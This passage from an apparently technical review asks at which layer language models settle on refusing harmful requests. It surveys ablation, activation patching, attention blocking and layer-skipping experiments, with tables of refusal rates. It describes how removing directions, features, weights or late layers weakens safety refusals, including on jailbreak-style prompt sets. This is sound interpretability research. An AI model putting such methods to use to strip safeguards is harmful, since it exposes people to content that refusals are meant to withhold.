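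As the first section described, halving the output of Sarvam's last attention part restored many refusals. This looks like a late override, and it shows that the outcome can still change in the last layer. It is less clear whether that layer re-evaluates the request. Its attention might push against refusal by the same amount on every request. Halving that push would then tip harmful requests into refusal if their refusal signal had been just too weak, while harmless requests would stay far below the threshold. This fits the side effects, since the change made the model refuse only one of 35 harmless requests. A researcher could test this by replacing the last attention part's output on a harmful request with its output on a matched harmless one. If the push is constant, the replacement should make little difference.

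### Refusal words before the reasoning

The last row of the Sarvam table is a reason to be cautious about the whole measurement. A log-probability of −38 is about 2 in 100 quadrillion, so refusal words had no real chance of appearing with or without the addition. If the reading comes from before or during Sarvam-30B's written reasoning, the next word is part of that reasoning, and "sorry" would be unlikely there even if the model were certain to refuse.

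The single-pass experiment therefore shows that the addition doesn't reach the output as a refusal word. The addition could still have affected the decision by making the reasoning slightly more cautious, which could lead to a refusal several hundred tokens later. It would be better to check for refusal words just after the reasoning ends. Kompella and Mahajan limit their claim about generation to Sarvam-30B because they ran the Qwen model without reasoning.

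Even in the finished answers of such models, refusals can be hard to detect from the wording. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by hand. A standard list of refusal phrases caught 36 per cent of the refusals, and a separate safety model caught 84 per cent.

They also found that the model's written reasoning can sustain a refusal. Steering against refusal reversed 39 per cent of refusals when the model had to keep its original reasoning, but 94 per cent when it could write new reasoning under the same steering. Ablating a direction at some layer doesn't delete the cautious text the model has already written, which later passes can still process. If a reasoning model still refuses after ablation, the cause might therefore be that text rather than a later layer's judgement of the request.

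### Features at three depths in Gemma

An experimenter can also remove a set of features instead of one direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses a state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used one on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. They switched off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests, one layer at a time, and used another language model to classify the answers to 20 harmful prompts.

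| Layer changed | Refusals | Deflections | Neither | Rise in compliance (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 9 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.85 |
| 31 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.75 |

At layer 31, the change often altered the form of the refusal. For example, "I cannot provide instructions" became an impersonal warning that the request was dangerous. The leading features at that layer represented apologies and safety warnings, whereas those at layer 9 represented concepts such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. Switching off the layer-31 features also weakened refusals to reveal the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), which have little to do with harm. These results suggest that layer 31 mostly produces the language of refusal. Weng and colleagues had found refusal writing at layers 28 to 31 of the same model.

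The evidence for a decision before layer 31 is much weaker. Each prompt accounts for 5 percentage points, so layers 20 and 31 differ by only three prompts in the "neither" column. Their compliance scores are almost equal, with intervals from 0.30 to 1.50 at layer 20 and from 0.15 to 1.50 at layer 31. Features could also be necessary at layer 31 because they carry forward a decision from layer 20. The weak effect at layer 9 might mean that the model hadn't yet used the harmful content to form a refusal, but the next layer tested is layer 20.

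A middle layer can influence whether a model refuses and also, like the late layers, how it words the refusal. Khindkar and Povarova added a harmfulness direction at layer 20 while the model answered questions about its system prompt, which it already refused to reveal without the added direction. It still refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal", together with some stock refusal phrases, rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions instead gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

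### Which weights carry refusal

All these experiments change the states of a running model. Another way to look for a deciding layer is to copy weights, the numbers set during training, from a model that refuses into one that doesn't. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The models in each pair had the same architecture but different safety training.

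The Qwen test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLP weights from the safety-trained model into the other restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs write most of the refusal signal. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

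The researchers then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that restored the most refusals. They ran this search on three sets of harmful prompts for each pair, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. Some of these wins were close to ties, which weakens the evidence for a narrow band. In one search on the Llama pair, no single block restored any refusals, so the researchers used other safe answers to break the tie. In one search on the Qwen pair, five of the seven blocks restored three refusals each.

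Layers 8 to 11 also did little by themselves, restoring 13 refusals on the 100 prompts for the Qwen pair. Adding further blocks raised the total to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, and the seventh and last block lowered it to 61. A gradual build-up explains these results more easily than a single deciding band, which would explain them only if the layers above it also needed safety training to respond to its signal. Neither explanation shows when the decision is made, because a layer can hold important weights even if the outcome becomes fixed elsewhere.

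Some weights work against refusal, as the late attention in Sarvam does. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's weights, chosen because they supported harmful answers. The models could still recognise harmful requests but refused more often, sometimes refusing harmless questions about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the removed weights normally inhibit refusal. A test for only the parts that promote refusal would miss these weights.

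### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating part of a model changes the inputs to later layers, so those layers may behave differently too. Researchers call it self-repair when the later layers make up for some of the loss.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used 861 harmful prompts to search Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sparse-autoencoder features whose removal ended refusal. Many of the features they found, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts they were supposed to matter for. Leaving these inactive features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which refusal ended from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, although ablating an inactive feature should have no effect. Removing the active features had evidently allowed some of the inactive ones to switch on and preserve the refusal.

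It's less clear that these features are a backup judgement of harm. In Llama, 74 per cent of the silent features that mattered became active after the ablation, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at that first marker can't contain anything about the request. The features there must be responding to the ablation itself, though their activity can affect later tokens. There is better evidence from Gemma that such features can affect refusal. When Prakash and colleagues artificially increased their activation, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher values refused to discuss it.

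Dormant features could mislead a test of persistence in two ways. Suppose Llama judges a request harmful at layer 12 and normally carries that judgement to the output. If a researcher removes the signal at layer 12, dormant features might switch on at layer 18 and make the model refuse anyway. The researcher might then conclude that layer 18 re-evaluates every request, although it doesn't in an ordinary run. Or suppose the researcher removes the harmfulness information at layer 8 and the dormant features again preserve the refusal. The model would then seem to have made its judgement by layer 8, four layers earlier than it actually does.

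Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair often involves nothing switching on. In their account, a later part of the network is coupled to the earlier signal all the time, and its contribution is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal, "own" is what the part contributes when that signal is absent, and γ is the strength of the coupling. The ordinary run has λ = 1, removing the signal gives λ = 0, and replacing it with its opposite gives λ = −1. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the part contributes −1 in the ordinary run and +1 after the removal. An experimenter who saw only those two values would think it had changed sides to compensate, but it followed the same rule throughout.

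They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models. Of 81 later units that the earlier signal could reach, 68 had a reliable coupling, and γ was negative in 52 of those. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at half strength, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. They read the judgement from a single token and didn't study refusal, so the same rule may not hold for refusal. The brake in Sarvam's last layer would be a good place to test the rule.

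If refusal does work this way, ablating the early signal will make it look less important than it is. Say the signal contributes 4 to the refusal score and the coupled late part contributes −1. Removing the signal takes away 4, but the late part moves from −1 to +1, so the score falls by only 2. Because the late part now adds to the refusal score, it also looks as if it has re-evaluated the request, even though it hasn't used the request again.

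Varying the strength of the ablation can help separate the two explanations. With a standing coupling, the later parts' outputs should change linearly with ablation strength, while a dormant backup should do nothing until the early signal falls below some level. It would be better to measure those outputs directly than to use sparse-autoencoder features, because the autoencoder sets weak activity to zero and could make a steadily responding feature look dormant. The researcher could also prevent both kinds of compensation by removing the early signal while holding the later parts' outputs at their values from the ordinary run.

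## Whether later layers read the request again

Removing a refusal signal at one layer doesn't stop a later layer from reading the request again and recreating the signal. Probes and lens readings can't detect this, so an experimenter has to change or hide the request from some layer onwards and see whether the model still refuses.

### Swapping the request partway up

The swap test needs a harmful request and a matched harmless one with the same number of tokens, such as requests to forge and to renew a prescription. The experimenter runs the harmful request up to layer l, replaces the states at all the request tokens with those saved from the harmless request's run, and then runs the later layers.

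Overwriting the request tokens once, at layer l, is enough. Everything they can attend to is then the same as in the twin's run, so their activations above layer l are the same too, and any later layer that attends to the request reads only the harmless version. The template markers and the decision position keep whatever information they took from the harmful request in the first l layers. If the later layers re-evaluate the request, some refusals should turn into answers.

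*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) points out that, after the last layer, a change to the prompt's states can reach the first answer token only through the final prompt position. Refusal would therefore survive a swap there in any model, so its survival at that depth is uninformative. The useful result is the lowest layer at which refusals start to survive.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tried a similar swap on three 32-layer models with questions like "What is the capital of Italy?". When they replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" in the lower layers, the models answered "Paris". When they did so in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome". But they swapped only the country's tokens, so the upper layers could still have used information about Italy from the states of the tokens after it.

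A cruder experiment in the same work closes that gap. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. When they did this in roughly the top 30 per cent of the layers, the models still named capitals as well as usual. For single-digit sums, a model trained for mathematics needed intact states until the top 10 per cent. The layer at which a model can stop reading its input therefore depends on the task. A model may likewise be able to stop reading a blatantly harmful request at an earlier layer than a borderline one, where every detail counts.

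### Blocking attention to the request

The blocking test hides the request instead of replacing it. In every layer from l onwards, the experimenter adds −∞ to the attention scores for the request tokens before the softmax. Their weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow in proportion so that the total is still 1. For example, weights of 0.7 on the request and 0.2 and 0.1 on two markers become 0, 0.67 and 0.33.

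The two tests can give different results because a swap gives the later layers evidence that the request is harmless, while a block gives them no evidence. A model that keeps refusing when its later layers can't read the request, but stops refusing when they read a harmless one instead, will pass the blocking test and fail the swap test.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, developed the block to study prompts that show a few translated sentences and then give a new one. They hid the examples at every layer from a chosen one onwards. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, translation quality levelled off once the block started at about layer 14 for French into English and layer 18 for English into French. By then the later tokens already carried the information that the task was translation. When they also hid the new sentence, LLaMA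 translated worse than usual wherever the block began.

So a model's middle layers can determine what it will do, while its later layers still need the input to do it. Similarly, a chat model's refusal could be determined at layer 15, while later layers still use the request to name its topic. The experimenter should therefore count refusals and ignore changes in their wording.

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used the same block to show that models work out the parts of a composite task at different layers. A similar experiment might show whether a model can label a request as harmful when the block starts at layer 10 but refuse it only when the block starts at layer 15.

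### The detour through the template

The blocking test could give a badly wrong answer if it only stops the decision position from attending to the request tokens. The template markers between them can still attend to the request and pass information about it to the decision position.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that most of the information reaches the decision position by this detour in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. During a harmful request, they replaced what the decision position read from one group of tokens with what it read during a harmless request of the same length. They did this for one attention head at first, then added more in order of importance, and used a direction in the last layer's state to measure how far the model moved towards compliance. Replacing the information from the markers had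 a large effect after only a few heads, while replacing the information from the request tokens had little effect. In most models, a wide gap between the two remained even as they added more heads.

The decision position's direct reading of the request matters so little that refusal would probably survive if that reading were blocked from layer 1. An experimenter who blocked nothing else might conclude that the judgement is settled by layer 1, even though the markers could still be reading the request at layer 25. Leong and colleagues didn't vary the layer at which the replacement began, so their result can't show when the markers finish reading. Their harmless requests also matched the harmful ones only in length.

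Later layers can still depend on the prompt's closing tokens more than 50 layers into the network. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-VL-27B that copied states from a run on a question into a run on the matching statement, which the model had refused. Replacing only the state at the final prompt position ended refusal in four of seven cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Replacing the states of all 22 tokens from the closing punctuation to the end of the prompt ended it in all seven at each of these layers. In the additional cases, the layers above must have used information from the other 21 tokens through attention. Seven cases are too few to say how common this is.

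Blocking the indirect route through the markers takes two steps. First, the experimenter stops every position after the request, including the markers, from attending to the request tokens above layer l. The markers then can't update their summary, so if the model still refuses, no layer above l needed to reread the request itself. But the markers still hold their earlier summary, so the experimenter also replaces their states with the twin's. If the model still refuses after both changes, the refusal must come from what the decision position held at layer l.

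If refusal disappears only when the markers' states change, the markers may hold information about harm that later layers use to form the decision. Alternatively, a marker may already hold the decision at layer 14, and the decision may then reach the decision position at layer 20, which the hypothesis allows. Replacing only the harmfulness information on the markers would help distinguish these explanations.

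### A small test on refusal in Gemma

No published study seems to have run either test on refusal, one starting layer at a time, with the detour closed. The closest is Tan's *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an unpublished application to MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. Tan tested the 18-layer model on three pairs of requests that differed in a single word, such as a request for a manual for assembling a bomb and the same request for a table.

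Tan reversed the swap test by copying states from the harmful run into the harmless one. Up to about layer 6, only the patch at the differing word raised the refusal score, and it raised it to the harmful run's level. Between layers 6 and 12 the effect moved to the final position, and after layer 12 patching any other position had no effect. The later layers therefore didn't respond when the state at "table" was replaced with the state at "bomb", or when the state at the token between that word and the final one was replaced.

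In the other direction, Tan replaced the output of groups of layers during the harmful request with their output during the harmless one. Replacing the attention output at the final position in layers 12 to 18 left most of the refusal score intact, while replacing the MLP output there removed at least half of the difference between the two runs. These results would make sense if the model had finished reading the request by layer 12 and its later MLPs were turning its decision into words. But those MLPs could also have been forming the decision from information already at that position.

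This result is too uncertain to rely on. Tan calls the work a largely negative result, and the score measured only the model's preference for "I" over all other tokens. When Tan replaced the output of the heads that carried information from the differing word to the final position, the refusal rate on more varied requests didn't fall. Another measurement conflicted with the patching result, suggesting that late attention contributes a lot to the preference for "I", and Tan couldn't explain the discrepancy.

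### Later MLPs pass the signal on

Weng and colleagues ran a larger experiment on what happens between an early signal and the final refusal score. They ran the model on a harmless request and replaced attention's outputs with those from the harmful twin's run, in the layers where these outputs best separated harmful from harmless requests. They then repeated this while resetting the MLP outputs in a later band of layers, which writes the refusal, to their values from the ordinary harmless run. They made all the changes at the decision position.

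Suppose the refusal score R is −3 in the ordinary run, 1 with the harmful attention copied in, and −2 with the MLPs reset as well. The copied attention has shifted the score by 4 and the reset has removed 3 of that, or 75 per cent. The measured results for models answering without written reasoning were:

| Model | Refusals of 100 harmless requests | With harmful attention copied in | With the later MLPs also reset | Share of score shift removed |
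|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

The reverse replacement, copying attention from harmless requests into harmful ones, also worked in Gemma. It raised the number of answers from 4 to 22 in 100, and resetting the MLPs lowered it to 5. In Llama the reverse replacement had no reliable effect on the score, so there was no effect for the reset to remove. With written reasoning switched on, the replacement hardly changed how often any model refused.

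The reset works partly because it covers several MLPs, and the choice of layers matters more in some models than in others. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs removed 30 per cent of the shift in Qwen3-8B, less than half as much as resetting the selected ones, but 74 per cent in Gemma. A comparison on 50 new pairs, with newly chosen layers, better shows the difference between MLPs and attention. Resetting MLPs removed 27 per cent of the shift in Llama, 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 83 per cent in Gemma. Resetting attention in the same layers removed 19 per cent in Gemma and increased the shift in the other two, by 15 and 35 per cent.

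These results show that later MLPs respond to what attention has brought to the decision position and pass the effect on to the output, but not that any later layer rereads the request. An MLP at the decision position has no access to the request tokens. It would respond the same way whether the lower layers had supplied a finished decision for it to convert into output or information about harm from which it still had to compute a decision.

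The attention reset can't detect rereading either. Suppose a head in layer 23 rereads the request tokens on every run and adds the same vector each time, since the experiment never changes those tokens. Resetting the head's output then has no effect, however much the model relies on it. The negative figures for Llama and Qwen show only that late attention slightly counteracted the copied signal. This may be because it reread the harmless request, or because it counteracts any strong refusal signal, as in the self-repair experiments.

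### A gate head and its amplifiers

There is also some evidence about where the heads that act after the judgement read. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced these heads in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, using 120 politically sensitive prompts and matched controls. At layers 15 and 16, the model forms a signal that separates the sensitive prompts from the controls. One attention head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, then attends to the sensitive word, but on controls with the same syntax it attends to punctuation. Later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, strengthen the signal towards refusal and attend mostly to formatting and position tokens rather than the sensitive words.

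Frank removed the gate and measured how much six later heads contributed to refusal words. Five contributed less, though the effect was partial, and the sixth contributed more. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate cut the later contributions by an average of 10.5 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for removing random heads at similar depths. In Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, where the gate and amplifiers appeared in the same order, removing the gate weakened three of five and two of three later heads, respectively.

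This fits an account in which one layer reads the sensitive content and later layers strengthen the result without reading that content again. But the formatting tokens may hold a summary of the request, so heads that attend to them could still be using its content. Most of the later contributions also remained when the gate was removed, so they must depend on other parts of the model as well. Frank found that MLPs carry a substantial part of the signal in parallel. The signal is also distinct from refusal, since Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of these 120 prompts.

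To test actual answers, Frank gave Phi-4-mini harmful requests and had human raters judge 33 answers per condition. All 33 answers were refusals in the ordinary run, compared with 32 without the gate and 8 without a group of ten heads spread across layers. Removing the ten heads had a large effect that is clear even in this small sample. For the gate alone, the 95 per cent interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, so the gate could matter a fair amount or not at all.

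### A combined test with worked numbers

Suppose an experimenter has a 32-layer chat model and 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless twin, and the model refuses 96 of the harmful ones. The experimenter makes the changes below after layer 16, then repeats them after layers 8, 12, 20, 24 and 28. Each harmful request also has a partner of the same length that is harmful in a different way. Swapping in the partner's states disturbs the network about as much as swapping in the harmless twin's, but doesn't remove the harm.

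The model could judge the original request again each time it processes a generated token, because the request is still visible in the lower layers. To prevent this, the experimenter lets generated tokens attend only to the replacement request, at every layer, and in the blocked condition stops them from attending to the request at all.

The table gives three possible sets of results as refusals out of 100. All the numbers are invented.

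| Change above layer 16 | Supports persistence | Supports re-evaluation | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Request tokens from the other harmful request | 94 | 93 | 61 |
| Request tokens from the harmless twin | 92 | 58 | 57 |
| All later positions blocked from the request tokens | 91 | 66 | 55 |
| Request tokens and markers from the harmless twin | 90 | 41 | 50 |
| The same, plus the twin's harmfulness information at the decision position | 88 | 30 | 47 |

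In the persistence column, refusal survives every change to the request. The last row is needed because refusal could survive all the other changes if the decision position held information about harm and a late MLP turned it into a decision. If refusal also survives the loss of that information, the decision was in place by layer 16. This conclusion holds only if the experimenter has changed the direction that the later layers use. To check this, the experimenter can make the same change at a lower layer, where it should reduce refusals.

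In the re-evaluation column, swapping in another harmful request reduces refusals by 3, while swapping in the harmless twin reduces them by 38. Both swaps cause a similar disturbance, so the later layers must be responding to what the request asks for. If the same gap appeared after layer 8 but was gone by layer 20, the model would still be reading the request at layer 8 and would have finished by layer 20.

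In the last column, swapping in the other harmful request reduces refusals nearly as much as swapping in the harmless twin, so the swap itself is disrupting them, perhaps by producing states that the later layers can't use. The experimenter would need pairs that differ in fewer words, or a smaller change to the states, because a larger sample wouldn't fix this.

The sample size depends on how large an effect the experimenter wants to rule out. Each request goes through both swaps, so the comparison is paired, and the number of pairs needed is roughly

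n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

where d is the fall in the refusal rate between the two swaps and p is the share of requests whose outcome differs between them. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In the re-evaluation column, d is 0.35. If 37 requests lose their refusal and 2 gain one, p is 0.39 and 23 pairs are enough. Detecting a fall of 10 points with p = 0.14 takes 108 pairs, or about 170 after a correction for testing six layers. A fall of 5 points with p = 0.09 takes about 280.

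With 100 pairs, the experimenter could therefore easily tell the first two columns apart but couldn't show that re-evaluation never happens. In the persistence column, the harmless twin leads to 2 fewer refusals than the other harmful request. If that difference comes from 5 refusals lost and 3 gained, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5, so the later layers could still be reversing the decision on one request in twenty.

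Counting refusals can also miss re-evaluation when the model refuses by a wide margin. If the harmless twin lowers the refusal score R from 8 to 2 on every request, the later layers are clearly responding to the request, but the model may still refuse every time. The experimenter should therefore also record R and include borderline requests.

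## Early exit and skipped layers

If the layers above layer l only carry a finished decision to the output, leaving them out should not change whether the model refuses. Researchers leave out computation in three ways. With early exit, the model stops at layer l and produces its next token from the state there. With layer skipping, it omits one or more layers and runs the rest. Looped models, which run the same layers several times, can run them fewer times.

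Early exit is the harshest of these tests because it removes the layers that put the refusal into words, as well as any later layers that might decide it. In the four-layer example used for the logit lens, layer 2 stores the decision and layer 4 turns it into a push towards "I". A model that stopped after layer 2 would answer "Sure", even though it had already stored the decision to refuse. Skipping only layer 3 would leave the refusal in place. If a model still refuses with some layers removed, that is good evidence that those layers didn't make the decision. But they may only have been needed to express the decision if the refusal disappears without them.

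### Answers that get worse in the later layers

Later layers can replace a correct answer from the middle layers with a wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as labelling sentences by sentiment, followed by a new item. In one version, all the example labels were consistently wrong, for example with every positive sentence labelled "negative". The researchers then read the predicted label at each layer with the logit lens, which for a one-word answer amounts to early exit.

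Accuracy with right and wrong examples was similar in the lower layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every task. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6 per cent, while switching off only the MLPs raised it to 38.0. The late heads were copying labels from the examples. The gain was much smaller in the two other models given the same test, at 2.7 and 0.9 percentage points.

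This is re-evaluation as the first section defined it, but in a task that doesn't involve refusal. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drop in Llama models and uses it to build a safeguard, in which the model answers from the first layer whose prediction is confident enough. But a wrong label is a word in the prompt that a late attention head can copy, and a harmful request usually doesn't contain a word for "refuse" or "comply". The result therefore shows that a transformer can reread its prompt in late layers, but leaves open whether it does so when refusing.

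In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied early exit to 169 harmful prompts that Llama 2 13B refused and 157 that Vicuna 13B refused. They took the first token of each answer from one of layers 1 to 5 and let the full model write the rest. Human raters then marked more answers as harmful, especially Vicuna's, and more as uninformative. The researchers concluded that harmful information is present in the early layers and that the safeguards act later.

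The claim about safeguards is easier to accept than the claim about content. Only one token came from an early layer, and the full model generated everything after it, so the harmful content may not have been in layer 5. An odd first token may have replaced the usual "I'm sorry". In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, a decision fixed at layer 13 would produce the same result as one fixed at layer 39.

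### Cutting an ordinary model short

Early exit also damages the text, and the damage can look like a change in refusal. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, counted a token from a middle layer as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely choices. When Kaplan applied the output step directly to layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen model, at most 1.4 per cent of tokens were acceptable. A trained correction, similar to a tuned lens, raised this to between 61 and 78 per cent. But when the model generated every token this way, the text stayed coherent for a median of only about eight tokens.

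The errors compound. If each token has a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance of eight in a row is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent. The odds are worse in practice, because every bad token becomes part of the text that the next pass continues, and Kaplan had trained the correction only on good text. Retraining it on the degenerate text made the output much less improbable but extended the coherent stretch only to nine tokens.

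Fluent text can still be wrong. Kaplan let three models exit halfway through their layers whenever their confidence was high enough. Each model had solved all 60 arithmetic problems at full depth, but with early exit they solved 10, 12 and 28, even though nearly nine in ten of one model's early tokens were acceptable. The answer to an arithmetic problem takes only a few tokens, so errors in them barely change an average over the whole text. Similarly, replacing "can't" with "can" in a refusal barely changes the average but reverses the meaning.

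This kind of test is more limited on newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, simulated an ideal exit rule that had access to how closely each layer's output matched the last layer's. When accuracy on a general-knowledge test was allowed to fall by up to 5 points, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69 per cent of its layers and Llama3-8B only 0.18 per cent. The newer model's states resemble its final output only near the last layer. A decision could still be present much earlier in another form, but early exit would not detect it.

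A control experiment in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning against measuring refusal on harmful prompts alone. The experiment cut Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model without recurrent depth, from 28 layers to 7. An automatic judge counted refusals on 95 per cent of harmful prompts and 99 per cent of harmless ones, but these were strings of syllables that formed no words. The cut model also solved none of 120 maths problems. The harmful prompts alone would have suggested that refusal survives the loss of three quarters of the network.

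Broken text can also be mistaken for compliance. Li and Harris tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 8 of its 32 layers permanently removed. Their judge rated 73 per cent of its answers to one set of harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 0.3 per cent for the full model. But removing the layers also cut the model's score on school maths from 70 to 2 per cent, and on another set of harmful requests, 98 per cent of its answers ended up repeating themselves.

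Azizi and colleagues therefore discard an answer before scoring it if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences have already appeared in it, or if more than 2 per cent of neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. This removes looping text but not all nonsense. The seven-layer Qwen produced random syllables, which seldom repeat, so 82 per cent of its answers to harmful prompts passed. The researchers also report the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The gap reveals the problem, because at −0.04 the seven-layer model refused harmful prompts slightly less often than harmless ones.

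Removing fewer layers left the ordinary models working, and it weakened refusal less than maths. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89 per cent of its refusal gap and 63 per cent of its maths score. This is what we would expect if the model judges harm early and carries the judgement forward. But two layers is a small cut, and only 35 per cent of the answers to harmful prompts passed the filter.

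### Skipping later layers in Llama-3

Li and Harris worked with versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip layers for some tokens and still write mostly readable text. The main version, FlexiDepth, always runs layers 1 to 16. From layer 17 up, a small added network called a router determines whether each layer runs for each token. The skipping therefore starts just above the layer where their probe could already detect harm.

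| Set of harmful requests | Harmful answers, full model | Harmful answers, FlexiDepth |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% |

The requests in the upper two rows are mostly plain, and those in the lower two use wording meant to get round a refusal. On plain requests, the model rarely gave a harmful answer even with late layers missing. For roughly a third of the others, whether the answer was harmful depended on the late layers. Broken text explains little of this, since only 4 per cent of FlexiDepth's WildJailbreak answers looped. Broken text is a bigger concern for DiffSkip, another layer-skipping version, where 92 per cent did.

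The first section compared running the skipped layers on the prompt with running them on the answer. The effect on harmless requests complicates that comparison:

| When the skipped layers ran | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| Reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| Writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

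Running the layers only on the prompt made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, so part of the fall to 9.6 per cent is a general shift towards refusal. Running them throughout kept both kinds of error low. The layers above 16 evidently do more than word a refusal that has already been decided, at least on requests like these.

Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time, on WildJailbreak prompts where 50.0 per cent of the answers were harmful. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone while the model read the prompt reduced that share to 21.9 per cent. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9 per cent, and restoring layer 32 did not change it. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote the answer did not change it either. These percentages are consistent with as few as 32 prompts, in which case the largest drop was from 16 harmful answers to 7.

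This result is hard to reconcile with a single deciding layer, because restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 was enough. A gradual build-up explains it more easily. On that account, many of these requests fall just short of the threshold for refusal, and either layer can make up the difference. Restoring certain other layers made harmful answers more common, so not all the late layers promote refusal. Zong and colleagues found something similar when they copied safety-trained weights into another model: the last block slightly reduced the number of refusals.

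Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive harm reading at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. This is strong evidence against treating a probe's reading as a decision. It doesn't show that decisions fail to persist, because the model may never have decided to refuse those requests, or may have decided before layer 20 to answer them.

The single-layer experiment from the first section is the closest to a direct test of persistence. In it, 6 of 176 refusals flipped (3.4 per cent). Li and Harris counted only cases where two automatic judges agreed. Running a layer that the model would have skipped also turned one harmful answer into a refusal. In both examples they print, the probe had already classified the request as clearly harmful at layer 16.

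The six cases show that a layer past the halfway point can change the outcome after harm has become readable. The other 170 show that this is unusual and that the model usually still refuses when any one late layer is skipped, as persistence predicts. But gradual build-up predicts much the same, because skipping one layer would flip only requests close to the threshold. The same prompt can also be counted several times, with a different layer skipped each time, so the 176 cases contain less information than 176 separate prompts would.

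Skipping many layers at once distinguishes these two accounts better, and which one holds seems to depend on the request. Plain requests mostly kept their safe answers, which suggests that the outcome was fixed by about layer 16 or that the push towards refusal was already far above the threshold. For many disguised requests, the outcome was not fixed by that layer and the push was not far above the threshold.

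Li and Harris also trained their own router, SafeDepth, to account for safety when choosing layers. On WildJailbreak, it used about a quarter less computation than FlexiDepth and gave harmful answers to 30.2 per cent of requests, compared with FlexiDepth's 41.7 per cent. The choice of layers evidently matters more than the number of layers run. The full model was still far safer, giving harmful answers to 8.3 per cent of requests.

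### Running a looped model for fewer loops

A looped model applies the same block of layers to its own output again and again:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

where h(k) is the state after k loops and x is the input. Azizi and colleagues studied two families. Ouro repeats its whole stack and normally runs four loops. Huginn has fixed layers at the start and end and repeats only the block between them, on average 32 times in training. Stopping such a model early changes none of its weights and does far less damage than cutting layers from an ordinary one.

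The researchers used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason before it answers, they found:

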